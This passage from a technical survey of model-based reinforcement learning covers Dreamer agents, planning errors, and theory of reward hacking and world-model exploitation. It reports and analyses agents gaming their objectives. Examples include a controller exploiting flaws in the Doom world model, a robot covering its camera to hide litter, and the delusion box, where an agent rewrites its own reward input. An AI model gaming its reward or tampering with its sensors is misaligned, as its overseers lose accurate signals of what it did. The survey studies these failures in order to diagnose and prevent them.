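If the value function currently gives the starting state a value of 3, training raises it towards 9.01. With λ = 0, the first return would be only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the starting state's value would take several updates to reflect the reward. With λ = 1, the first return would be 11.75 and would depend on every predicted reward but only the last value. With the original λ, if the third step ended the episode, R₃ would be 10 and R₁ would fall from 9.01 to 6.68.

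A reward error also changes the returns of earlier steps. In the same example, if the true third reward were 0, R₁ should have been 3.83, so the error of 10 two steps later adds 10 × (γλ)² ≈ 5.18. With Dreamer's γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error on the fifteenth step still adds 42 per cent of its size to the first return. The value function then learns from the inflated returns, which spreads the error to states further back.

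After 5 million real steps, Dreamer's average score across 20 tasks with camera images was 823, and PlaNet's was 332. Both used the same kind of world model. Hafner and colleagues reran PlaNet with every action repeated twice, but the original version repeated actions two to eight times, depending on the task. PlaNet's 12-step plans therefore covered less time in the rerun on most of its original tasks, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

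Another comparison tested Dreamer against a policy trained in imagination without a value function. That policy was short-sighted and did well only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking. The value function let Dreamer handle tasks in which the reward comes much later, and made its results depend less on the length of the imagined runs.

### Following the reward model's slope

The 2019 Dreamer uses the reward model for more than its scores. Since the policy, dynamics, reward model and value function are all neural networks, training can work out how a small change in an action would change the predicted return. For the reward one step later, with s′ as the imagined next state, the chain is

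$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}$$

The alternative is a policy gradient such as Reinforce, which tries actions and needs only the resulting numbers. It makes an action more likely if its return R exceeds the expected value v, and less likely if it falls short:

$$(R - v)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 − (x − 3)², where x is the car's position. At x = 2 the slope is 2, so Dreamer learns from a single imagined step that the car should move towards higher x. Reinforce might try 2.5 and 1.5, which score 9.75 and 7.75. If v is 8.75, the first action gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1. This also moves the policy towards higher x, but Reinforce needed two trials, and it needs far more with many actions over many steps.

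Following the slope of the predicted reward is efficient when the slope is right, but fitting a reward model to recorded rewards does not check the slope. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000x) to the prediction above changes the predicted reward by at most 0.01, but it can change the slope by 10, enough to reverse the direction in which the policy moves. The ripple would hardly affect Reinforce. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but accurate reward predictions on held-out data are still no evidence of an accurate slope.

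Gradients also multiply along an imagined rollout. If each step of the dynamics magnifies a small change by a factor of 1.5, fourteen steps magnify it almost 300 times. The 2025 version of DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE for all its policies.

A steep reward model causes trouble even for an agent that never uses the slope, because a small error in the imagined state then produces a large error in reward. Timor and colleagues quantify this for a fixed policy in a deterministic environment. The error in the estimated return is at most

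$$\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_f$$

where ε_r and ε_f are the largest one-step errors of the reward model and the dynamics, and L_r, L_π and L_f measure how steep the reward, policy and dynamics are. Halving the steepness of the reward halves the second term. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, and in 525 numerical tests it typically overstated the real error about 65 times, so it is a better guide to what matters than to how large the error will be.

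### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 trains its policy without practice in the real environment. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and gave the agent the task of finding a diamond. People who know the game take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find one, and have to make a series of tools along the way.

The first phase uses no rewards. One network learns to compress video frames, and a transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. The transformer replaces the recurrent memory of earlier Dreamer agents. Its input covers the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it cannot use anything older.

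The second phase adds the policy and the reward head. A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens, each of which can draw information from the others. Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens, which carry the current task, such as "mine iron ore". These can draw information from everything in the world model, but no other token can draw information from them, so the task can affect the imagined future only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the world model could learn that recordings labelled "mine diamond" tend to contain diamonds, and then imagine diamonds regardless of what the agent did.

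From each agent token, the policy and reward heads predict the actions and rewards for the current step and the next eight. The reward head uses DreamerV3's two-hot output. The labels come from events logged in the recordings, with a reward when the player completes one of 20 tasks.

Successes are rare in ordinary play, so half of each batch consists of sequences in which a player completes a task, and the other half is a uniform sample of the recordings. The policy learns to copy players using only the successful half. The dynamics model learns only from the uniform half, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call optimistic generations. If one attempt in 100 at a task succeeds, the success rate in the mixed batch would be about 50 per cent, and a world model trained on that batch would imagine success far too often.

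Hafner and colleagues describe no such restriction for the reward head. If it trains on both halves, it could have the same optimism when the imagined frames don't show clearly whether the player has succeeded. This could plausibly happen with crafting, because the world model sometimes renders inventory items unclearly or changes them over time.

In the third phase, the policy practises in imagined futures that start from recorded situations. The transformer stays frozen, and only the policy and value heads change. (Training the whole transformer helped slightly but cost more.) The policy loss uses the sign of each advantage and ignores its size:

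$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

D⁺ contains the imagined steps whose returns were at least as high as the value function predicted, and D⁻ contains the rest. With α = 0.5, the two sets have equal weight. Ignoring the size of the advantage limits how much one greatly overestimated reward can distort an update, but it also gives a meaningless advantage of 0.01 the same weight as a real one of 10.

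The last term, with β = 0.3, penalises the policy for diverging from the frozen copy that learned from players. If that copy gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance and the new policy always takes it, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 1000 ≈ 2.1. The agent can become more reliable at things players do, but it is penalised heavily for actions they almost never take. The world model has also had the least chance to learn the consequences of those actions.

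Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games, and the table gives the percentage in which it obtained each item. The first three agents only copy players. They differ in whether the policy was trained from scratch or started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 or Dreamer 4's world model.

| Starting point of the policy | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
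|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| World model, then imagination training | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Imagination training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent trained in imagination obtained a diamond in seven games, and the agent without this training never did. If the training made no difference, all seven successes would come from the same agent less than 2 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but the trained agent still fails to obtain a diamond in more than 99 games out of 100.

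Most of the gain over copying from scratch came from the world model's representation, before any reinforcement learning. The task labels were just as important, since without them the copying agent built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 per cent of games. During the test, the agent took each subtask from a fixed list of 25 written by the researchers, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Dreamer 4 therefore learned to carry out the stages of a long plan that people had supplied. Hafner and colleagues do not report what happens without the data mixture, the one-way agent tokens or the penalty, so the support for those choices is mainly the reasoning behind them.

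Other ablations concern generation speed, which limits how much a policy can practice in imagination. The basic video model generated 0.8 frames per second on one graphics card. After changes to the training objective and architecture, the final model generated 21.4 frames per second, with better image quality.

### Results in late 2026

Minecraft remains the usual test of long tasks, but studies use different rules, which makes their results hard to compare. *Embodied Graph* (2026) describes a world model built around relations between objects. Its agent was the only one in the comparison to find diamonds within 5 million training steps, in a version of the game where blocks break faster. Mirror, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 per cent of games after about 10 million steps, against 1.7 per cent for DreamerV3, which played the easier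 version of the game. These games ended after 30 minutes or at the first death, so the 8.6 per cent is not directly comparable with Dreamer 4's 29 per cent. Neither Mirror nor DreamerV3 found a diamond under these conditions. However, Mirror played only 128 games, and an agent with Dreamer 4's diamond rate of 0.7 per cent would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding none in that many games.

Other successors aim to make the imagined trajectories more accurate. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts how strongly the memory state can grow or shrink from one step to the next, so that errors build up more slowly. The agent outperformed DreamerV3 on eight of nine control tasks and raised the success rate of a simulated drone from 53.8 to 73.8 per cent. The strongest damping was not always best, because damping also erases information the agent needs to remember.

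For video world models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes two further approaches. World-VLA-Loop feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model, which fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. Horizon Imagination generates several future frames in parallel to make longer imagined runs practical.

### Grounds for choosing

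Search and a trained policy differ most obviously in how much computation they need at decision time. The table lists how many one-step predictions each planner makes with its dynamics model. The figures for DINO-WM's planner on Push-T come from *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026).

| Agent | Plans × rounds × horizon | Model steps per search | Actions executed per search |
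|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 1,000 × 10 × 12 | 120,000 | 1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 512 × 6 × 3 | 9,216 | 1 |
| DINO-WM | 300 × 30 × 5 | 45,000 | 25 |
| DROPJ | 15 × 1 × 15 | 225 | 4 |
| Dreamer | None | 0 | 1 |

To choose an action, Dreamer only has to update its latent state and run the policy once, so a trained policy is well suited to a fast robot with a small onboard computer. Dreamer can also use less total computation. If each action lasts two steps, a 1,000-step episode has 500 decisions, for which PlaNet runs 60 million model steps. Dreamer's 100 updates per episode use 3.75 million. In practice, a million environment steps took about 3 hours with Dreamer and 11 with PlaNet.

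Search is better than a trained policy when the reward keeps changing. PlaNet can use a new reward model from the next decision onwards, provided the latent state contains what the new reward depends on. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner that likewise needs only a new goal image when the goal changes. Dreamer has to retrain its policy and value function, though it can do so in imagination. TD-MPC2's planner can use a new reward model immediately, but its value function still reflects the old reward. Because the planner looks only three steps ahead, the old reward would dominate most decisions until the value function was retrained. A planner without a value function is therefore much easier to work with while an engineer is still collecting human judgements and refitting the reward model every day.

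When consequences arrive after the planning horizon, a pure planner has to search further ahead, which hurt performance on Cheetah even with perfect predictions. A value function avoids the longer search, whether the agent plans or follows a policy, but it has to learn from many predicted rewards, and their errors affect its estimates.

The two methods are also vulnerable to different errors in the reward model. PlaNet compares 10,000 plans for each decision and favors those whose reward is overestimated. It can find an unusual sequence of actions that exploits an error in one particular state. A policy is less able to do this because the same network has to act in every state. But it trains against the reward model over many thousands of updates, so it can learn to exploit an error shared by many states. A policy trained with gradients of the predicted reward can find such an error faster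 than one trained by trial and error.

An agent trained only on recordings gets no real experience between updates, so it has no chance to discover that a habit doesn't work. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such an agent's learning remains constrained by the existing data. Dreamer 4, for example, works within that limit by penalising its policy for departing from the players' behaviour. A planner can get similar protection by searching only among small changes to a cloned policy's actions, as SAILOR does. For a robot working from old recordings with a reward model that nobody has tested on new behaviour, either restriction is a safer start than an open search.

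## How planning exploits errors in the reward model and the dynamics

The plan with the highest predicted return may be good, or the models may overrate it. Three kinds of error can make a racing car's plan look better than it is:

- The specified reward is wrong. The designers reward speed because they want fast laps, and the car drives in fast circles on a wide piece of road. Both networks predict this correctly.
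- The reward model misjudges a correctly predicted state. The world model predicts that the car will cut across a patch of pale, dry grass, and the reward model scores pale grass as tarmac.
- The world model predicts a state that would not occur. It predicts that the car will hold a bend at full throttle, and the reward model rightly gives a high score to a car on the road. The real car slides off.

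The circling car and the car on the pale grass are examples of reward hacking, while the car in the bend is an example of model exploitation.

### Telling the failures apart

In all three cases the predicted return was high and the real drive was useless, so the outcome alone doesn't identify the cause. An engineer can find it by running the same actions from the same starting point in the world model and in the real environment, then scoring both trajectories with each reward. With made-up numbers:

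| Trajectory and reward | Fast circles | Pale grass | Full throttle in the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, learned reward | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Imagined, specified reward | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Real, learned reward | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Real, specified reward | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Real, designers' own judgement | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the learned reward is high on the imagined trajectory but low on the real one, the error is usually in the dynamics model. If the learned reward is also high on the real trajectory but the specified reward is low there, the error is in the reward model. If both rewards are high on the real trajectory, only a person watching the drive can find the error.

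Scoring the imagined trajectory with the specified reward takes more work, because someone has to decode the latent states into images and judge them. It is worth doing when the world model and the reward model may both be wrong. For example, the world model may generate a blurred state that never occurs, and the reward model may score it highly. The learned reward then drops on the real trajectory, as it would if only the dynamics were wrong, but the decoded video shows nothing worth rewarding.

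Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, made this kind of comparison for planners that minimise the distance to a goal image. On Meta-world's robot-arm tasks, they computed this distance both from the frame the simulator reached and from the frame the world model predicted. The distance from the real frames ranked a random successful plan above a random failed one 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the predicted frames and 50% for guessing. The distance was a good measure of success, so the poor ranking came from errors in the predictions.

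Planning can also fail without exploitation. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, DINO-WM's planner failed on 20 development problems. In 17 of them, its cost function rated a known solution better than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search had missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. Engineers should check for search failures first, because a wider search may fix them but can make exploitation worse.

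Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, paired imagined and real Atari runs that followed the same actions, and used the same detector to read the rewards from both. They then replaced a few imagined steps with the corresponding real ones. Replacing the steps around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70 per cent of the error in return. Replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed 15 per cent, slightly less than replacing randomly chosen steps. The frames around rewards and episode ends were about as well drawn as the rest, so looking for badly drawn frames would not locate the steps responsible for most of the error.

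### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Even a model with no overall bias tends to overrate the plan it selects. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous driving, calls this the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true return, and the predicted return of each has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return, which is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2, so the predicted return of the chosen plan is, on average, about 3.2 too high.

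| Number of plans | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Jia and colleagues approximate the overestimate as σ√(2 ln N) for N plans with errors of size σ, which is about 3.7σ for 1,000 plans. Search width matters less than accuracy, because going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 adds only about 0.6σ, while doubling the size of the errors doubles the overestimate.

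The overestimate does no harm in this example because every plan is equally good. When the true returns differ, a wider search still does no harm as long as the errors are equally large for every plan. For example, if the true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans looks 4.6 better than average but is really 2.3 better, which is still more than a narrower search would have achieved.

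Planning can go wrong when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar plan has a true return of 2, which the model predicts exactly. The alternatives are unfamiliar plans with a true return of 0, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 alternatives, there is a 21 per cent chance that the model ranks at least one above the familiar plan. With 100 the chance is 90 per cent, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100 per cent, so a wider search makes the agent more likely to choose a worse plan.

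*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a limit for a similar problem in language models, where beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial answers and extends them. If the true difference in quality is Δ and the scores have noise σ, the largest useful number of candidates is

$$1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

That is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise.

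### Longer plans and related errors

A longer horizon adds more errors to each plan's total reward. Suppose the reward model's error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the plan has 16 steps. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the same error repeats at every step, because the car stays on the pale grass, the standard deviation is 1.6. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is overrated by 1.3 when the errors are independent and by 5.2 when they repeat. Drift in the imagined states adds further error, even when the reward model is accurate for a single step, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) points out.

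Measurements show a milder effect than the worst case. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the predicted return exceeded the return received by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. Much of that gap comes from a value function that is optimistic by design. Although a network's gradients can be very wrong, the same experiments gave no evidence that gradient-based planning exploited the model more than random sampling did.

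Short plans also have drawbacks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that received only the first observation and predicted everything after it. It succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it planned 5 steps ahead and in 36 per cent when it planned 30 steps ahead. Longer plans allow more error, but five steps give little information about progress towards a distant goal.

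If the errors aren't independent, the average overestimate can be larger or smaller. Plans that share most of their actions also share most of their errors, which makes it smaller. If the 1,000 plans fall into 10 groups, and all the plans in a group have the same error, the average overestimate drops from 3.2 to 1.5. An error common to every plan doesn't affect which plan is chosen.

In the cross-entropy method, once some overrated plans score well, later rounds sample more plans like them. Jia and colleagues treat their formulas as predictions to test, not guarantees, because the formulas assume a fixed set of candidate plans.

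Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the effect of extra planning rounds by running the cross-entropy method on DINO-WM's Wall task, where the agent has to get through a door. They executed the current plan after every round, without replanning along the way. The plans solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the current plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

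The fault lay in the dynamics, because the real and predicted costs use the same formula and differ only in the final frame. Tian and colleagues traced the problem on this task partly to recordings in which the position labels disagreed with the images. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the search later lost between 0 and 68 per cent of the problems it had solved, and in six of those combinations it lost 8 per cent or less.

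### The Doom experiment

A trained policy can exploit errors in the learned dynamics too. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in their Doom experiment, where they trained a controller to dodge fireballs using only the world model. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear.

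The reward was the number of steps survived, so there was no learned reward to exploit. The controller instead exploited the dynamics model, which also predicted death. It had an unusual advantage in taking the memory state h as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The controller could learn which movements led to values of h from which the model predicted no fireballs.

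Ha and Schmidhuber's world model ended an episode only when the predicted chance of death was above 50 per cent, a rule they found more stable than sampling the outcome at random. The model would therefore never end an episode at a step with a 40 per cent chance of death, although a player in the real game would survive ten such steps in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report whether the controller exploited this.

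They then varied the sampling temperature τ, which sets how random the draw of the next latent code is. At a low temperature, the world model nearly always generates the most likely future. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely futures more common than the model predicts.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the world model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
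| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At τ = 0.1, the controller survived almost to the limit of 2,100 steps in the world model, but did no better than a random player in the real game. The monsters in the world model never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model could not switch to the part of its distribution in which fireballs appear. Almost any policy would therefore have scored well there. The evidence that the controller searched out flaws comes from its behaviour in the early runs, not from this result, although it is the most dramatic in the table.

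At τ = 1, which samples from the model's unaltered predictions, the controller still survived about a third longer in the world model than in the real game. At τ = 1.15 it survived longer in the real game, because the added randomness made the world model's version harder.

### Exploiting the reward model alone

To study errors in the reward model separately from errors in the dynamics, Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, let the planner try its plans in the true simulator. They trained reward models on comparisons between clips with the Bradley–Terry loss. The planner sampled 256 plans around the one proposed by a cloned policy, then executed an average that gave more weight to plans with a higher predicted return. The temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the top plans. Gentle search spreads the weight over many plans, while hard search puts nearly all of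 it on the plan with the highest predicted return.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

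Hard search with the learned reward did worse than gentle search in every row, and much worse than the cloned policy it started from. Except on Hopper, hard search with the true reward beat the cloned policy, so the search itself did not cause the poor results. On Hopper, even search with the true reward led to falls that happened after the 20 steps each plan covered.

The most worrying case is the drawer task with a reward model trained on human labels. The person's answers agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs they could decide, and the reward model predicted held-out answers with 97 per cent accuracy. Yet under hard search the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, and in the run that Bakshi and Bose illustrate, it pulled at the air in front of the handle. Their control experiments suggest that the failure came from the lack of rankings for the 55 pairs that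 the person could not tell apart. When they ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but with only the decided pairs it never did. The planner has to choose among very similar plans, and the labels did not show which of two very similar clips was better.

Held-out accuracy did not reveal the errors because it was measured on plans other than the planner's candidates. The reward model trained with 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. Bakshi and Bose prove that harder search raises the expected true return of a plan drawn from the weighted candidates only while the predicted and true returns of those candidates are positively correlated. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries also test for errors among the plans that the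 reward model scores highest.

Search against a learned reward isn't always harmful. On a window-opening task, it improved the return with every number of labels tested. With 2,000 labels, it was no longer harmful on the drawer task, though it still was on the plate task. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model on two of the tasks, hard search still raised the return with the true reward and lowered it with the learned one. Their main reward models were small networks that took the simulator's state as input, so a reward head on a world model's latent state could behave differently.

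*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) reports the same kind of failure in policy training. A simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and its only reward was a vision-language model's judgement of whether the video showed success. Across five random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model produced many false positives, often when the robot had only picked up the nut. The robot practised in the simulator and not in a world model, so the error was purely in the reward model.

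Even a low rate of false positives can cause this when success is rare. If one early attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the reward model wrongly rewards 5 per cent of the failures, the policy receives about 50 rewards for failing for every reward it receives for succeeding, so it learns to repeat the rewarded failures.

### When a proxy can reverse a ranking

These experiments all used flawed models, and a better model might seem to remove the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to maximise an imperfect reward, or proxy. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

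$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which reverses the true ranking. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the eight possible combinations of clean rooms, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

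That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return of 0.1 and a true return of 0.1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Lowering the probability of cleaning the attic can make the first robot's advantage in proxy return arbitrarily small, while the true loss from choosing it over the second stays large.

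Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. For a finite set of policies, a useful, unhackable proxy does exist, except in a special case that a later paper identified.

That later paper is *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the argument from rewards to dynamics. The reward is now the same throughout, and the two returns come from the true dynamics 𝒯 and the world model's dynamics 𝒯′. The pair is exploitable if some π and π′ satisfy

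$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

In the example of the bend, π brakes and π′ stays on the throttle. Braking is better on the real track, but staying on the throttle scores higher in the world model.

The return is linear in the reward but not in the dynamics, so the proof needs a new approach. It uses the gradient of each return, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The return predicted by the world model has the gradient (1, 0), and the true return has the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which is a fairly similar direction. A small step in the direction (1, −2) raises the predicted return at a rate of 1 but lowers the true return, which changes at a rate of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

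A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. The paper proves that if they point in the same direction at every policy, the two models rank all policies identically. Exploitation is therefore unavoidable on any set that contains a policy and all small changes to it, unless the models agree on every ranking or one of them values all policies equally. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitation. The result of Skalse and colleagues is a special case.

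For finite lists of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee for rewards. Its counterexample has three policies: one always earns the full reward, one never earns any, and one falls in between. Every possible world model ranks them correctly, so there is no exploitation. It is a counterexample only because the guarantee requires two models that rank the policies differently without allowing exploitation, and here all models give the same ranking.

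### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

Any case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. The paper constructs the match by keeping the true dynamics and defining a new reward for each state-action pair, equal to how much more often π′ visits that pair than π does. In the bend, this reward is positive for being on the grass at high speed and negative for being on the road after braking. A car that planned with a perfect dynamics model and this bad reward would also choose the throttle over the brake. The engineer therefore can't tell from the choice of policy which network is at fault, and has to compare the imagined trajectory with the real one.

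Some errors in the reward have no equivalent in the world model, and improving the world model can't remove them. Suppose the only two policies are to always accelerate and to always brake. The true reward is 1 for every step on the throttle, and the wrong reward is 1 for every step on the brake. The wrong reward reverses the ranking of the two policies. No error in the dynamics could do this, because each return depends only on the actions.

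### The safe horizon

Because tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, the paper also defines a weaker property. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the world model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the total variation distance between its prediction and the truth. No such disagreement is possible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

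$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1, the largest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A world model whose predictions are never off by more than 1 per cent is therefore safe up to an effective horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, which requires δ to be below about 0.000009. Even if the designers tolerate reversals of 33, a tenth of the largest possible return, δ must stay below about 0.0003. Imagining only 16 steps doesn't relax these limits, because the horizon in the formula comes from the discount factor and the value function covers the later steps.

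The same paper also gives a simpler rule, that the effective horizon should stay below √(ε/δ). The largest reversal the rule allows therefore grows with the square of the horizon, from 100δ at γ = 0.9 to 10,000δ at γ = 0.99.

These limits are hard to use directly. As with Subramanian and colleagues' bound, an average error on test data can't establish δ. The formula also assumes that the reward is correct, and the theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can observe the state fully. A world model with continuous latent states built from camera images meets neither of the last two conditions.

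### What the theorems leave open about harm

The unavoidability theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference is large enough to notice. If one car averaged 900.1 points and another 900.0, but the second scored higher in the world model, that would count as exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's world model at τ = 1.15 was surely exploitable in this sense, yet a controller trained in it comfortably solved the real game. Skalse and colleagues also describe their definition as conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

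The safe horizon does deal with size, but only as a worst case. The formula can't be improved in general, because in one two-state example the reversal is exactly as large as it allows. In other examples the reversal is far smaller. The paper compares four pairs of models in a three-state problem at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10:

| Relationship between the models | Largest error δ | Actual reversal | Reversal the formula allows |
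|---|---|---|---|
| One model values all policies equally | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Same ranking | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The exploitable pair with the larger error has the much smaller reversal. The harm a world model's errors do depends on where they fall, which a single number for their size doesn't capture.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to practical harm. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs only if maximising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. The same threshold can be applied to Bakshi and Bose's results, with the cloned policy as the base. On Cheetah, the cloned policy scored 412. Gentle search exceeded that with 480, but hard search with the same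 reward models fell below it with 262.

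## Whether rewarding the believed state prevents sensor tampering

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with the camera, even if its networks make no mistakes. Suppose a cleaning robot starts with ten pieces of litter on the floor, and its reward is minus the number of pieces in the camera image. It has time either to pick up eight pieces or to cover the lens. Cleaning earns −2 and covering the lens earns 0, so the robot covers the lens. A better world model doesn't help, because it would correctly predict a dark image with no litter in it.

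Rewarding the latent state might prevent sensor tampering, since the latent state can describe both the room and the picture of it. The idea is older than today's latent world models, and it is still supported mostly by argument rather than experiment.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau generalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result.

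A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

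$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 67 per cent. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent, so even an agent that does its job well will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. The predictor, for example, could feed itself an easily predicted sequence. Only an agent built to gain knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because it would learn nothing new about the world from its own program. The arguments concern idealised agents with unlimited computation, and most are not full proofs.

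### Utility on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then scores the model's hidden states z, weighting each possibility by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard compares this to caring about one's dogs. An owner can believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen without seeing them, and watching a film doesn't change that belief.

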